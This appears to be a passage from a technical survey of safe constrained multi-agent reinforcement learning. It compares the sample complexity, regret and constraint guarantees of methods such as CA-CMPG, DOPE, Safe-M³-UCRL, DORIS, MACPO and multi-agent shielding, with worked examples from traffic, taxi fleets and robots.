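A *generative model* is a simulator that returns a sample transition for any chosen state and action. Agents can use it to try dangerous actions without hurting anybody. The solver draws the same number of samples for every state, action and step, estimates a model from them, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to find a good policy within the limit.

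A policy that just meets the limit in the estimated model may break it in reality, so the solver tightens the limit slightly. A tighter limit costs reward, at a rate of up to 2H/ζ per unit of cost. Here ζ is the margin by which every agent can meet the limit whatever the others do. To keep this loss below ε, the tightening can be only of order εζ/H, and the estimated costs have to be at least that accurate. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, and this is where the factor 1/(ε²ζ²) comes from. (The solver finishes by averaging the occupancy measures of its successive policies, which gives the other agents one fixed policy to respond to.)

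Over all rounds, the total is of order

n S H⁸ (A₁ + … + Aₙ) / (ε³ζ²),

apart from logarithms and a smaller term for comparing policies. S is the number of joint states and Aᵢ the number of actions of agent i. One factor of H/ε comes from the number of rounds, and the solver accounts for the rest. Song, Mei and Bai's earlier turn-taking method for games without constraints also needs about 1/ε³ samples. According to Alatur and colleagues, the extra 1/ζ² and the higher power of H are the price of a solver that must always return a safe policy.

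### Samples from the real environment

Without a simulator, the agents have to learn by acting, and they should stay within the limit as they learn. Alatur and colleagues use DOPE, a single-agent method by Bura and colleagues, as the solver. DOPE keeps every episode within the limit with high probability, but it comes with a bound on regret rather than on the number of samples needed.

They convert one into the other. Over K episodes, DOPE's regret is at most about C√K, where C = SH³√A/c and c is the margin of a known safe policy. The average regret is then C/√K, so after 4C²/ε² episodes at least one of the policies that DOPE has used must be within ε/2 of the best. Nobody knows which one, so the agents run each of them for another 16H²/ε² episodes, times a logarithm, and keep the one with the highest average. One solve therefore takes about C²H²/ε⁴ episodes, and the whole search takes order

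n S² H¹⁰ (A₁ + … + Aₙ) / (ε⁵c²)

samples. Halving ε multiplies the simulator bound by 2³ = 8 and this one by 2⁵ = 32. Doubling the number of steps multiplies them by 256 and 1,024. For the two cars, which have four joint states and a margin of 0.02, the bounds at ε = 0.1 come to about 20 billion and 33 trillion samples, leaving out constants and logarithms.

In the 2024 conference version, Alatur and colleagues ask whether the factor 1/ε⁵ can be improved. It probably can, because testing every policy is wasteful. All of DOPE's policies are safe, so none of them earns more than the best safe policy, and at least half must fall short by no more than twice the average. Ten policies drawn at random would include one of these with a probability of more than 99.9%. If the agents test only a few random draws, a solve takes order 1/ε² episodes and the whole search order 1/ε³, the same power of ε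 as with a simulator. (This argument is not in the paper.)

Newer solvers can also help if the agents are allowed to break the limit while they learn. The method in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* needs no simulator and returns a policy with no violation after about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes. Using it in CA-CMPG-E would again bring the total to order 1/ε³. But the method plans with optimistic cost estimates, and its bound on violation during learning is not zero.

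### A safe start and a safe reply

The agents need a feasible joint policy before the first round. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that finding one is NP-hard even when all players share the constraints and each player's own safe choices form a convex set.

With a single shared limit, at least in small games, one controller can find a safe starting policy by choosing every agent's actions to minimise the cost, ignoring rewards. This problem always has a deterministic solution, which splits into one policy per agent. But the controller has to search through all joint actions, and it needs the transition probabilities, which exploring agents don't have. In practice, somebody would have to supply the starting policy. This is easy at the junction, where keeping every car stationary prevents collisions.

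The version with DOPE needs a further assumption. DOPE requires a fallback policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and the current joint policy often can't serve as one, because good replies tend to bring the cost right up to the limit. After round 2, for example, the cars' expected collisions are exactly 0.02. Alatur and colleagues therefore assume that whenever the other agents' policies are part of a feasible joint policy, the agent whose turn it is can find a reply that brings the cost at least c below the limit.

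Two cars satisfy this assumption, but three cars under one cap don't, because two of them can use up the whole cap. A smaller c makes the assumption easier to meet, but the number of samples grows as 1/c². The assumption comes from DOPE, and Alatur and colleagues suggest that other solvers might not need it.

### Two tests with known transitions

Alatur and colleagues tested CA-CMPG on a 4×4 grid. Two agents start in the same corner and share the sum of their rewards, which come mostly from reaching a target cell. They collide if they are on the same cell anywhere else. Each episode has six steps, and the limit is 0.1 expected collisions. In 20 runs, the agents began with no collisions and reached an equilibrium within about five rounds, with expected collisions close to 0.1. In the final policy, one agent always takes the same path, while the other chooses between two paths and meets the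 first agent with probability 0.1.

The second test was a congestion game with eight agents, four actions and two steps per episode. Each episode is equally likely to start in either of two states, safe or unsafe. An agent gets a higher reward when others choose the same action. But if more than half of the agents choose the same action in the safe state, the game moves to the unsafe one, where rewards are much lower. The agents incur a cost of 1 if more than half choose the same action in the first step of an episode that starts in the unsafe state. Over 50 runs, the agents settled on a policy that splits them between the two highest-reward actions in the unsafe state.

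The limit in this test was 0.5. As the paper describes the game, no policy could exceed this limit, because only half of all episodes start in the unsafe state. The limit should therefore have had no effect, so either the description is incomplete or something else caused the agents to divide.

Alatur and colleagues add that this game may not be a potential game, in which case their theorem doesn't cover it. Taking turns can still work if the game is close to a potential game. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies games with a function that changes by nearly the same amount as an agent's gain when that agent changes its policy, with an error of at most α. It shows that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions is such a game for some α. A policy change that gains an agent more than ε/2 then raises the function by more than ε/2 − α, so the search must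 still end if ε is larger than 2α.

Both tests show that taking turns can find an equilibrium that stays within a limit. They don't test safe exploration, because they gave the agents the transition probabilities, which left nothing to explore.

### Learning without turns

Taking turns requires coordination, and all agents but one have to wait. Jordan and colleagues let all agents learn at the same time. Each agent sees the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and a cost common to all agents, but not the other agents' actions or policies.

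Their algorithm, iProxCMPG, is a *proximal-point* method, which means that each update penalises distance from the current policy. Written in terms of rewards, the ideal new joint policy maximises

Φ(π) − ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η)

subject to C(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η) + β ≤ b,

where πₜ is the current joint policy, ‖π − πₜ‖² the squared distance from it, η a step size and β a small safety margin. If the current policy already has the margin β, it satisfies the condition itself, because its distance from itself is zero. The problem therefore always has a solution, and every solution keeps the margin.

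The penalty also removes the averaging problem. In the sofa game, averaging the pairs of probabilities (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) takes the cost 1/16 over the limit. Half the squared distance from any fixed policy is exactly 1/16 lower at the averaged pair than its average over the two original pairs, so adding it to the cost cancels the excess. With a small enough η, the penalty does the same in any of these games, and each update becomes a convex problem.

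The agents solve this problem approximately, in small steps. If the estimated cost is within the limit, give or take a tolerance that shrinks over time, each agent adjusts its policy to raise its own reward. Otherwise, each adjusts its policy to lower the cost. In a potential game, a small change in one agent's policy has the same effect on the potential as on that agent's reward. The agents' separate steps therefore add up to one step on the joint problem, without a Lagrange multiplier.

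With exact gradients, the method needs about 1/ε² updates of 1/ε² steps each, or 1/ε⁴ steps in total. When the agents must estimate everything from experience, each update takes about 1/ε³ steps and each step about 1/ε² episodes, for a total of about 1/ε⁷ episodes. This is more than the 1/ε⁵ of Feng and colleagues' method, which uses a multiplier, and more than 1/ε^4.5, the best bound that Jordan and colleagues cite for independent learning without constraints.

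The safety guarantee is weaker than DOPE's. At the end of each update, the agents pick one of the recent policies at random and keep it, and the expected cost meets the limit only on average over this draw. The policy they draw may exceed the limit, and the policies they run during the update may too, since the method corrects an excess only after it has appeared in the estimates. The analysis also assumes that all agents draw the same policy, so they need a shared random number even though they never communicate otherwise. The theorem guarantees that one of the updates produces an approximate equilibrium but doesn't identify which one.

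Like CA-CMPG, the method has to start inside the limit, in this case strictly inside. It also needs a version of the Slater condition that holds for every update.

Jordan and colleagues simulated two games using estimated gradients. In one, up to eight factories chose between clean and dirty production under a pollution tax and had to keep their total output above a minimum. In the other, small electricity producers decided how much to sell under a cap on total sales. Learning converged in both games, and the agents met the limits approximately or on average. A brief violation does little harm in these games, so the looser guarantee may be enough.

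| Method | Source of samples | Order in ε | Cost of halving ε | Limit while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-CMPG-E with a simulator | Generative model | 1/ε³ | 8 times | Not needed in the simulator |
| CA-CMPG-E with DOPE | Real episodes | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | Holds in every episode, with high probability |
| iProxCMPG | Real episodes | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times | Holds for retained policies, on average over a random draw |

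### Sample complexity and regret

All the bounds in the table are on *sample complexity*, the number of samples that agents need to identify a good joint policy. Regret is the total reward they lose while learning. If two teams each find a policy within 0.1 of an equilibrium after 10,000 episodes, they have the same sample complexity, even if one earned nearly full reward throughout and the other earned nothing.

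Agents could lose many points with DOPE, because it repeats its fallback policy for about S²AH⁴/c² episodes at the start of each turn. For a car at the junction, this is 1.3 million encounters in which it never leaves the line, and the search may have as many as 320 turns. The sample bound includes these encounters but does not include the points that the car fails to earn.

Low regret leads to a good policy, as the conversion for DOPE shows, but finding a good policy doesn't guarantee low regret. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, examine standard PAC ("probably approximately correct") sample bounds. Such a bound fixes one accuracy ε in advance. An algorithm that meets it may lose almost ε in every episode forever, so its regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. They propose a stronger guarantee that covers all values of ε at once and does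 imply a regret bound.

Agents that know the length of the run can get a weaker result by learning first and then keeping the policy they have found. If learning takes about 1/ε⁵ episodes, they may lose everything in that phase and up to ε in each of the remaining episodes, a total of order 1/ε⁵ + εT. The best choice is ε = T^(−1/6), which makes both terms T^(5/6). Over a million episodes, that is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. (This calculation ignores all other factors, which are very large here.)

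In a game, the loss also needs a definition. Work on potential games often uses *Nash regret*, which is the largest gain any agent could have made in each round by changing only its own policy, summed or averaged over the run. Guo and colleagues analyse it for sequential maximum improvement, a method like CA-CMPG but without constraints. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies Nash regret for agents that learn without a coordinator.

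UCB-CSAPO has the opposite strengths to CA-CMPG-E with DOPE. Its regret grows only as √T. When the rewards are fixed, its average policies come within ε of an equilibrium after order 1/ε² episodes, so halving ε takes four times as many episodes. But it lets the players exceed the limit by a total of order √T, and it applies only to zero-sum games with an additive limit.

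## Which guarantees survive with many agents or large state spaces?

The sample bounds for CA-CMPG-E grow with the sum of the agents' action counts and with the number of joint states. If each robot in a warehouse can be in 20 places and has 4 actions, adding a robot raises the sum of action counts by 4 but multiplies the number of joint states by 20.

| Robots | Joint states | Joint state-action pairs |
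|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 400 | 6,400 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3.3 billion |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 11 billion billion |

At a million visits per second, visiting each of the ten robots' joint state-action pairs once would take about 340,000 years. UCB-CSAPO avoids this growth in table size because neither player affects the other's transitions, so each keeps its own table. V-learning, which Chen and colleagues use to obtain their sample bound for correlated equilibria, removes joint actions from the table but keeps joint states. Larger problems need an assumption that makes most of the table redundant, and the guarantees that can be proved depend largely on which assumption is chosen.

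### A crowd in place of its members

The taxis in a fleet of ten thousand differ mainly in location. *Mean-field control* therefore replaces them with the mean-field distribution μ, the share of the fleet in each place. On a map of 625 cells, μ is 625 numbers, no matter how many taxis there are. The theory models one representative taxi, which chooses its action based on its own position and μ, and assumes that all the others use the same policy. Strictly speaking, μ describes an infinite population.

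The agents must be identical and share one goal. Mean-field *games* are the version for competing agents. The mean-field model also leaves out encounters between individual agents. In the two methods below, a policy gives one action for each state and distribution, so at the junction it would send all the waiting cars at once or none.

Pásztor, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Efficient Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first general regret bounds for learning a model in this setting. Their algorithm, M³-UCRL, has no constraints. The next state of the representative agent is f(s, a, μ) plus noise, where f is unknown. From past episodes, the algorithm builds a prediction m and an uncertainty σ, which play the role of visit counts and error radii. The model must be *calibrated*, which means that with high probability

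|f − m| ≤ βσ

for all states, actions and distributions at once, in every episode, with a known factor β. The algorithm then chooses the policy and the dynamics together, so that the planned reward is as high as any f within these limits allows.

The proof starts from optimism. The planned reward is at least the reward of the best policy, so the regret of an episode is at most the difference between what the policy promised and what it earned. If rewards and policies change smoothly, that difference is at most a constant times the distance between the planned distributions and the real ones, added up over the episode. An error in the first step puts the crowd in the wrong place for the second, where it affects everybody's movements again. Each step can multiply the error by up to

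L̄ = 1 + 2(1 + L_π)(L_f + 2βL_σ),

where L_π, L_f and L_σ limit how fast the policy, the dynamics and the uncertainty can change. For T episodes of H steps, the regret is at most of order

β L̄^(H−1) √(H³ T I),

apart from the smoothness constants of the reward and the policy. I measures how much uncertainty the model can still meet over the whole run.

The mean-field regret bound doesn't depend on the number of agents. Pásztor and colleagues compare it with the bound for H-MARL, a method that models N agents separately, which has an extra factor of N^(H/2). For 10,000 agents and 12 steps, that factor is 10^24. But the mean-field bound still grows exponentially with episode length H, through the factor L̄^(H−1). If an agent's next position is its old position plus its action, L_f is 1 and L̄ is at least 3, so over 21 steps this factor is at least 3.48 billion.

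It is also unclear when the regret grows more slowly than T. Gaussian processes, a statistical model that supplies both m and σ, are provably calibrated for suitable f, and the growth rate of I is known for them when the inputs are ordinary vectors. Here one input is a distribution, a case that Pásztor and colleagues leave open. The factor β can also grow during the run, and the bound contains roughly its Hth power.

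M³-UCRL did far better than the bound guarantees in a simulation with 21 steps per episode. A crowd started in one corner of a four-room building and had to spread out evenly through narrow corridors. After 30 episodes, the algorithm earned a reward of 77.86, compared with 78.26 for a policy optimised with known dynamics. A table-based learner failed to match this in over 10 million episodes of a discrete version of the task.

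### A limit on the distribution

Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024) add a constraint to this method in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* and call the result Safe-M³-UCRL. They require h(μ) ≥ b at every step, where h is a function of the distribution μ. Unlike a limit on expected total cost in a constrained MDP, this requirement doesn't let a well-spread fleet at noon make up for a clustered one at six.

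The paper's main example of h is entropy, −Σ μ log μ, which is highest when the fleet is evenly spread. With four districts and a threshold of 85% of the maximum, a fleet split 70/10/10/10 breaks the limit at 68%, while one split 50/20/15/15 meets it at 89%. "Unsafe" here means that some districts have too few taxis. The limit applies to the fleet as a whole and does not guarantee anything for individual taxis or passengers.

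Searching over all plausible dynamics is intractable, so the algorithm uses *hallucinated* transitions:

f̃ = m + βση, with every component of η between −1 and 1.

Suppose the model predicts that a taxi will move 500 metres north, with βσ equal to 60 metres. The planner can set η to 1 and assume a move of 560 metres, or set it to −1 and assume 440. In effect, η is a second policy that selects the outcome the planner assumes, and one neural network can produce both the action and η. The real taxis use only the actions.

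A planner that picks its own luck can easily plan a fleet that looks safe and isn't. The remedy is a margin. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the average distance that taxis would have to move to turn one into the other. If h changes by at most L_h per unit of this distance, and the planned distribution μ̃ is within D of the real one, then the real fleet respects the limit whenever

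h(μ̃) ≥ b + L_h D.

The algorithm is thus optimistic about reward and pessimistic about the constraint, like C-UCRL for one agent. It enforces the tightened limit with a *log-barrier*, which adds log(h(μ̃) − b − L_h D) to the reward at each step, multiplied by a weight that stays fixed, unlike a Lagrange multiplier. This term falls towards minus infinity as the plan's slack approaches zero, so the optimiser stays strictly inside the limit.

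With high probability, every distribution the fleet passes through in every episode is safe. This guarantee needs a calibrated model, smooth dynamics and policies, a safe starting distribution, and a policy that meets the tightened limit. It does not come with a regret bound. The proof for M³-UCRL doesn't carry over directly because it needs the planner to have the best policy available in every episode, and the tightened limit may exclude that policy. OptPess-LP has the same problem with one agent and solves it with a large reward bonus.

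The margin itself can be enormous. Jusup and colleagues bound D after t steps by

2tβ L̄^(t−1) × (largest σ).

In the main experiment, an episode has 12 steps, β is 1 and L_h is set to 0.1. With L̄ at its minimum of 3, the margin at the last step is about 425,000 times the largest value of σ, the model's uncertainty. The grid has 625 cells, so the maximum entropy is log 625 ≈ 6.44, and a threshold of 85% of that leaves slack of at most 0.97. A plan can therefore qualify only if σ is below 0.0000023 everywhere, which is about 3 centimetres on a map nearly 14 kilometres wide. Even 0.1 is too low for L_h on this grid, because where one cell holds twice as many taxis as its neighbour, moving a few taxis between them changes the entropy by about 17 per unit of distance.

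### Simulated taxis in Shenzhen

That experiment used taxi trajectories recorded in Shenzhen over five weeks in 2016. Each episode covers one evening from 7 to 10 pm in 15-minute steps, on a grid of cells about 550 metres wide. The simulated operator tries to match the fleet's distribution to demand. Demand is so concentrated that a perfect match would reach only 67% of the maximum entropy. The constraint requires at least 85%, so the operator has to send some taxis to quiet residential districts.

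When the policy learned from one taxi's reports, it was volatile for 60 episodes, but by episode 80 it performed as well as one trained with known transitions. It needed 25 episodes with five taxis reporting and 15 with ten. The fleet stayed within the limit throughout execution and was far inside it, at 96% of the maximum. Policies trained with a limit of 50% never fell below 85%. The barrier evidently makes the fleet much safer than the limit requires, but it also leaves more demand unmet.

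The guarantee doesn't explain this success. Eighty evenings with one taxi provide 960 observed movements, each with a random error of about 240 metres. Even an ideal average of them would be off by nearly 8 metres. Jusup and colleagues also modelled the transitions with an ensemble of ten neural networks, and they acknowledge that the ensemble isn't guaranteed to be calibrated.

The infinite population is also an approximation. When 10,000 separate taxis followed the learned policy (Shenzhen had about 17,000 at the time), entropy fell from 96% to 92% of the maximum, still within the limit. A fleet of fewer than 238 taxis couldn't meet this limit under any policy, because it couldn't occupy enough cells. The policy also sent some taxis into water, which a limit on the overall spread doesn't prevent.

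In a second test, agents on a circular track received higher rewards in some places than others. Safe-M³-UCRL kept the entropy of the agents' distribution at or above 95% of its maximum throughout an episode. The unconstrained method, which penalizes crowding in the reward, fell below that level. A larger penalty could presumably have prevented this, but an operator would have had to find it by trial and error.

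### Learning from similar actions

Another way to avoid a large table is to assume that similar choices have similar consequences. *Multi-Agent Learning in Contextual Games under Unknown Constraints* applies this assumption to a repeated game in which no state carries over between rounds. Before each round, all players see a *context*, such as the weather. Each player chooses one of K actions, then observes the other players' actions and noisy values of its own reward and costs. A player's reward can depend on everyone's actions, but its constraints depend only on its own action and the context.

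A *kernel* expresses the similarity of two choices as a number. With the common squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of one degree, thermostat settings of 20 and 20.5 degrees have a similarity of 0.88, while 20 and 23 degrees have 0.01. A night at 20 degrees therefore gives much information about 20.5 and almost none about 23. The method assumes that rewards and costs have a bounded norm in the kernel's function space, which rules out functions that change too abruptly. Gaussian processes then give a confidence interval for every action, including untried ones.

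The algorithm, c.z.AdaNormalGP, estimates rewards by the upper end of the interval and costs by the lower end. An action is "asleep" for a round if its lower cost estimate is above the limit. The player draws from the remaining actions, giving more weight to those that would have done well in earlier rounds.

If the intervals are correct, an awake action's true cost can exceed the limit by at most the width of its interval, 2βσ, because its lower cost estimate is within the limit. Trying the action narrows the interval. Over T rounds the widths add up to order γ√T, where γ is the *maximum information gain*, a measure of how much T observations can reveal about the function. This bounds the violation without letting safe rounds offset unsafe ones. The bound is useful only if γ grows more slowly than √T, which depends on the kernel. The cost function doesn't depend on other players' actions,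 so the number of players doesn't affect this bound. It can affect the regret, because the reward function depends on everyone's actions.

The regret has a similar term, plus one for the contexts. With Z possible contexts, the context term is of order √(ZT log K). If contexts vary continuously in d dimensions, it is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)) times √(log K). Over a million rounds, that power of T is 10,000 for a single dimension, such as temperature, and about 139,000 for five.

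When all players use such an algorithm, their record of play approaches a *constrained contextual coarse correlated equilibrium*, which assigns each context its own probability distribution over joint actions. At this equilibrium, averaged over the contexts that occurred, every player's expected constraint violation is zero and no player can gain by switching alone to a policy that is feasible in every round. The approximation error is at most the largest average regret or average violation of any player.

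In the experiment, three buildings chose settings for their heat pumps, and the electricity price depended on total consumption. Over 500 rounds of two simulated days each, the algorithm learned settings that kept the average night temperature in the comfortable range, while a version without constraints let it fall below that range. These temperatures are averages over 1,000 draws from the learned settings, so individual draws may still have been too cold. The buildings interact only through the price. A shared limit on total consumption would be a coupled constraint, which the paper leaves to future work.

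### Opponents that keep changing

*Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (Zhan, Lee and Yang, 2022) studies games with states and transitions. Its algorithm, DORIS, controls one player and treats all the others as a single opponent who may change policy arbitrarily between episodes. Its regret is measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight, given the policies the opponent actually used. This measure is more demanding than the regret that Ding and colleagues bound for UCB-CSAPO, under which the two couriers who always go north have zero regret.

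DORIS keeps a probability distribution, which Zhan and colleagues call a *hyperpolicy*, over a finite class of policies. In each episode it draws a policy, plays it, and then learns which policy the opponent used. It uses all the data so far to optimistically estimate what each of its policies would have earned against that opponent, and updates the probabilities by mirror descent. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Qinghua Liu and co-authors that low regret of this kind is exponentially hard to achieve without seeing the opponent's past policies.

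To cope with large state spaces, DORIS estimates values with functions from a chosen class, such as linear functions of a few features. If the class is rich enough to contain the true values, regret over T episodes is of order

H² √(T d log(N|Π|)),

when rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. |Π| is the number of policies and N the effective size of the function class. The dimension d is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations in which each can expose an error that the earlier ones didn't. An opponent who reacts to the player's past adds the logarithm of the number of its own policies.

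The amount of data DORIS needs grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, but its computing time grows with the number itself. With 20 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, there are 4^100 deterministic policies. The logarithm of that number is only 139, yet DORIS would have to update about 10^60 probabilities after every episode. If all agents run DORIS, their average play comes within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium after order 1/ε² episodes. This bound depends on the sum of the agents' logarithms, so it avoids exponential growth in the number of agents only if d, which depends on the function class, stays small. For a plain table, the standard upper bound on d is the number of entries, which grows exponentially with the number of agents because the table covers every combination of their actions.

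The paper also has a constrained version, DORIS-C, with regret and constraint violation of order √T. It covers only constrained MDPs with one agent, which plays a game against a fictitious opponent that sets the Lagrange multiplier. The violation bound lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

Extending DORIS-C to real opponents would face two problems described earlier. First, DORIS-C assumes strong duality, which fails in the example of the two sofa robots. Second, if arbitrary opponents can influence the cost, they can act as the road does in the driver's game of Mannor and colleagues, where no algorithm keeps both regret and violation growing more slowly than T. Learning the opponent's policy after each episode wouldn't help, because that result holds even though the driver knows what happened in past rounds.

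### Local information in a network

In many large systems, agents mainly affect their neighbours. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that one agent's influence on another's transitions falls exponentially with their distance in a network. The agents maximise the average of their objectives, and each has its own constraint, which other agents can affect through the transitions. Each agent bases its decisions and value estimates only on the agents within κ links.

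The number of state-action pairs then grows exponentially with the size of a neighbourhood. If the warehouse robots form a line and κ is 2, a neighbourhood has 5 robots and 3.3 billion state-action pairs, whether the line has ten robots or a thousand. On a square grid, a neighbourhood has 13 robots and over 10^24 pairs. The method therefore suits sparse networks and agents with few states.

Objectives and constraints can be nonlinear functions of the occupancy measure, such as its entropy. The algorithm handles them with a *shadow reward*, the rate at which the objective changes as the agent spends more time in a given state and action. For entropy this is −log q − 1, where q is the current share of time, so the shadow reward is about −0.08 when q is 40% and about 2 when q is 5%. The agent can then follow ordinary policy gradients, recalculating the shadow rewards as its policy changes.

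*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this earlier method because its agents need every agent's Lagrange multipliers, which may reveal private information. In the paper's algorithm, DSPD, agents send their true multipliers and policy parameters only to immediate neighbours and keep running estimates of all other agents' values. This limits direct disclosure, but the paper also proves that the estimates converge to the true values, so agents can still learn a great deal about non-neighbours. Each policy may depend on the states and policy parameters of agents up to κₚ links away.

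Ignoring distant agents leaves an error that more data can't remove. For DSPD, this error is of order γ^((κ+1)/κₚ). Here γ is now the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and κₚ = 1, the expression is 0.31 for κ = 10 and 0.11 for κ = 20. With κₚ = 2, it is 0.33 even at κ = 20.

Both papers prove convergence to an approximate *stationary point*, a combination of policies and multipliers that no small adjustment improves. The method of Ying and colleagues needs about 1/ε^3.5 samples, so halving ε takes about 11 times as many. A stationary point can still be a poor solution, as the sofa game shows, although the game's shared cost differs from the constraints in these papers. Two robots that each walk fast with probability 1/3 are at a stationary point with a multiplier of zero. They respect the limit but earn 2.67, less than the 3 they would get by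 always walking slowly.

A stationary point may even be unsafe. Dai and colleagues cap the multipliers, and their definition of a stationary point includes points where a multiplier can't rise further because it has reached the cap. With a cap of 2 in the sofa game, two robots that always walk fast would be at a stationary point, although they violate the constraint.

| Method | What keeps the problem small | Result on reward | Result on the constraint |
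|---|---|---|---|
| M³-UCRL | Identical, cooperating agents | Regret bound | No constraint |
| Safe-M³-UCRL | Identical, cooperating agents | No regret bound | Holds at every step with high probability, if the tightened problem has a solution |
| c.z.AdaNormalGP | Similar actions, no transitions | Regret bound | Total excess of order γ√T, no offsetting |
| DORIS | Simple value functions, revealed opponents | Regret of order √T | No constraint |
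| DORIS-C | Simple value functions, one agent | Regret of order √T | Net excess of order √T |
| Ying and colleagues; Dai and colleagues | Influence limited to a neighbourhood | Stationary point | Part of the stationarity condition |

The last row has no regret bound, and its convergence results don't limit how often the agents break their constraints while learning. The agents estimate gradients from episodes played with their current policies and, unlike agents that use optimistic methods, aren't directed towards actions whose effects are still uncertain. If car 1 has almost stopped going in the first step, it will collect almost no data on whether car 2 now leaves room for it.

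## How do the methods with proofs compare with deep safe multi-agent learning?

Robots with many joints have too many states for a table, so researchers who train teams of them usually represent policies with neural networks. Most of this work assumes that the agents cooperate for a shared reward. When there is a theorem, it usually covers an idealised version of the algorithm, and the evidence for the version people run is experimental.

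### Small steps in sequence

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) presented two algorithms for such teams, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Each agent has its own limits on its expected total discounted cost. An agent's cost at each step depends on the shared state and its own action, so other agents can affect that cost only by changing the state.

In MACPO, the agents act together and then update their policies one after another, in random order. Each agent looks for a policy that raises the team's reward, given the new policies of the agents that have already updated. It scores actions by their *advantage*, the expected gain from taking an action now instead of following the current policy. The team's advantage is the sum of what the first agent adds, what the second adds given the first agent's action, and so on. If no agent's contribution is negative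 and the policies change only a little, the team's reward can't fall, so a *trust region* keeps each new policy close to the old one.

Costs need small steps too. Gu and colleagues bound an agent's new cost by

old cost + estimated effect of its own new policy + ν × (total distance that all agents move).

The distance is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence at any state. The coefficient is ν = 4γA/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and A is the largest cost advantage of any of the agent's own actions. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600. One unit of slack then allows a total distance of about 0.000025 per round, which is enough for one agent to move an action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.504.

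Their theorem states that if the agents start with a safe policy and calculate everything exactly, every policy they use during training respects the limits, and the reward never falls. But the proof estimates each agent's cost using the other agents' old policies, which is valid only if no agent can affect another's later costs. Suppose robot 2 leaves a box in an aisle with probability 0.02, and robot 1 incurs a cost of 1 whenever it finds one there. Robot 1's own actions make no difference, so A and ν are zero, and the bound implies its cost can't rise if it keeps its policy. Yet if robot 2 starts leaving a box with probability 0.04, robot 1's cost doubles. Gu and colleagues explicitly allow such effects, so the safety part of the theorem doesn't hold for the coupled problems it was meant to cover.

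The neural-network version also departs from the theorem. It limits the average distance over visited states, approximates rewards and costs with linear functions, and checks each step on sampled data. If a step leads to an unsafe policy, the agent takes a recovery step aimed only at lowering its cost.

MAPPO-Lagrangian uses Lagrange multipliers instead. It builds on multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), a standard deep-learning method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction per update. Each agent's multipliers restart at zero in every round, and in the experiments the agent adjusted them only five times per round. Unlike the multiplier in UCB-CSAPO, they therefore don't accumulate constraint violations across rounds. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian doesn't guarantee that hard constraints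 are met.

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots that must avoid obstacles such as walls, with different agents controlling different joints. Both algorithms started with unsafe policies, which the theorem's assumptions exclude, and quickly reduced the cost to about zero. Three unconstrained algorithms kept violating the limits, although one, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the safe methods on every task.

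### Overriding unsafe actions

A *shield* checks agents' chosen actions and replaces unsafe ones before they take effect. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) constructs shields before learning starts, using a rule such as "two agents never share a cell" and a coarse model of the environment. It solves a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves and the shield chooses the agents' actions. The solution is a set of states in which the shield can always keep the agents safe. During learning, the shield blocks any joint action that would leave this set, changes as few agents' actions as possible, and penalises the agents it corrects.

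At the junction, a shield would hold one car back whenever both tried to go. The cars could then earn 1 and 0.5 points, compared with 1 and 0.51 in the best equilibria under the cap of 0.02 collisions, so avoiding every collision loses only 0.01 points. The loss is much larger when car 1 is alone among the cyclists. Going carries some risk in both steps, so a shield that rules out every possible collision would never let the car leave the line. It would earn nothing, whereas the best policy within the cap earns 2/3.

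ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tried to prevent collisions with penalties alone, on four grid maps with two agents each. Raising the penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions among independent learners, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets. A central shield prevented every collision, but its size grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the researchers couldn't compute one for more than two agents on these maps.

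They therefore divided the space among several *factored* shields, which agents join and leave at the borders. In two tests, four agents had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the same learning algorithm caused about 207 collisions in one test and 14,419 in the other. But coordination between shields can slow the agents down. On one of the two-agent maps, the average reward was 38 with factored shields and 74 with a central shield.

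*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that any policy under a shield is safe, both during learning and after deployment. This guarantee assumes that the model captures every relevant danger and that the agents can't bypass the shield.

*Barrier functions* do a similar job for continuous movement. A function h is positive when the agents are safe, for example the distance between two robots minus the minimum allowed. A filter then permits only actions for which

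h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) h(current state),

with κ between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.2 and the robots have 2 metres to spare, they must keep at least 1.6 metres after one step and 1.28 after two, so the margin never reaches zero. The filter needs a model of how the robots move, and in every state it must find at least one action that satisfies the condition. Gu and colleagues object that such methods depend on specific assumptions about the state space and the dynamics.

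### Safety at every state

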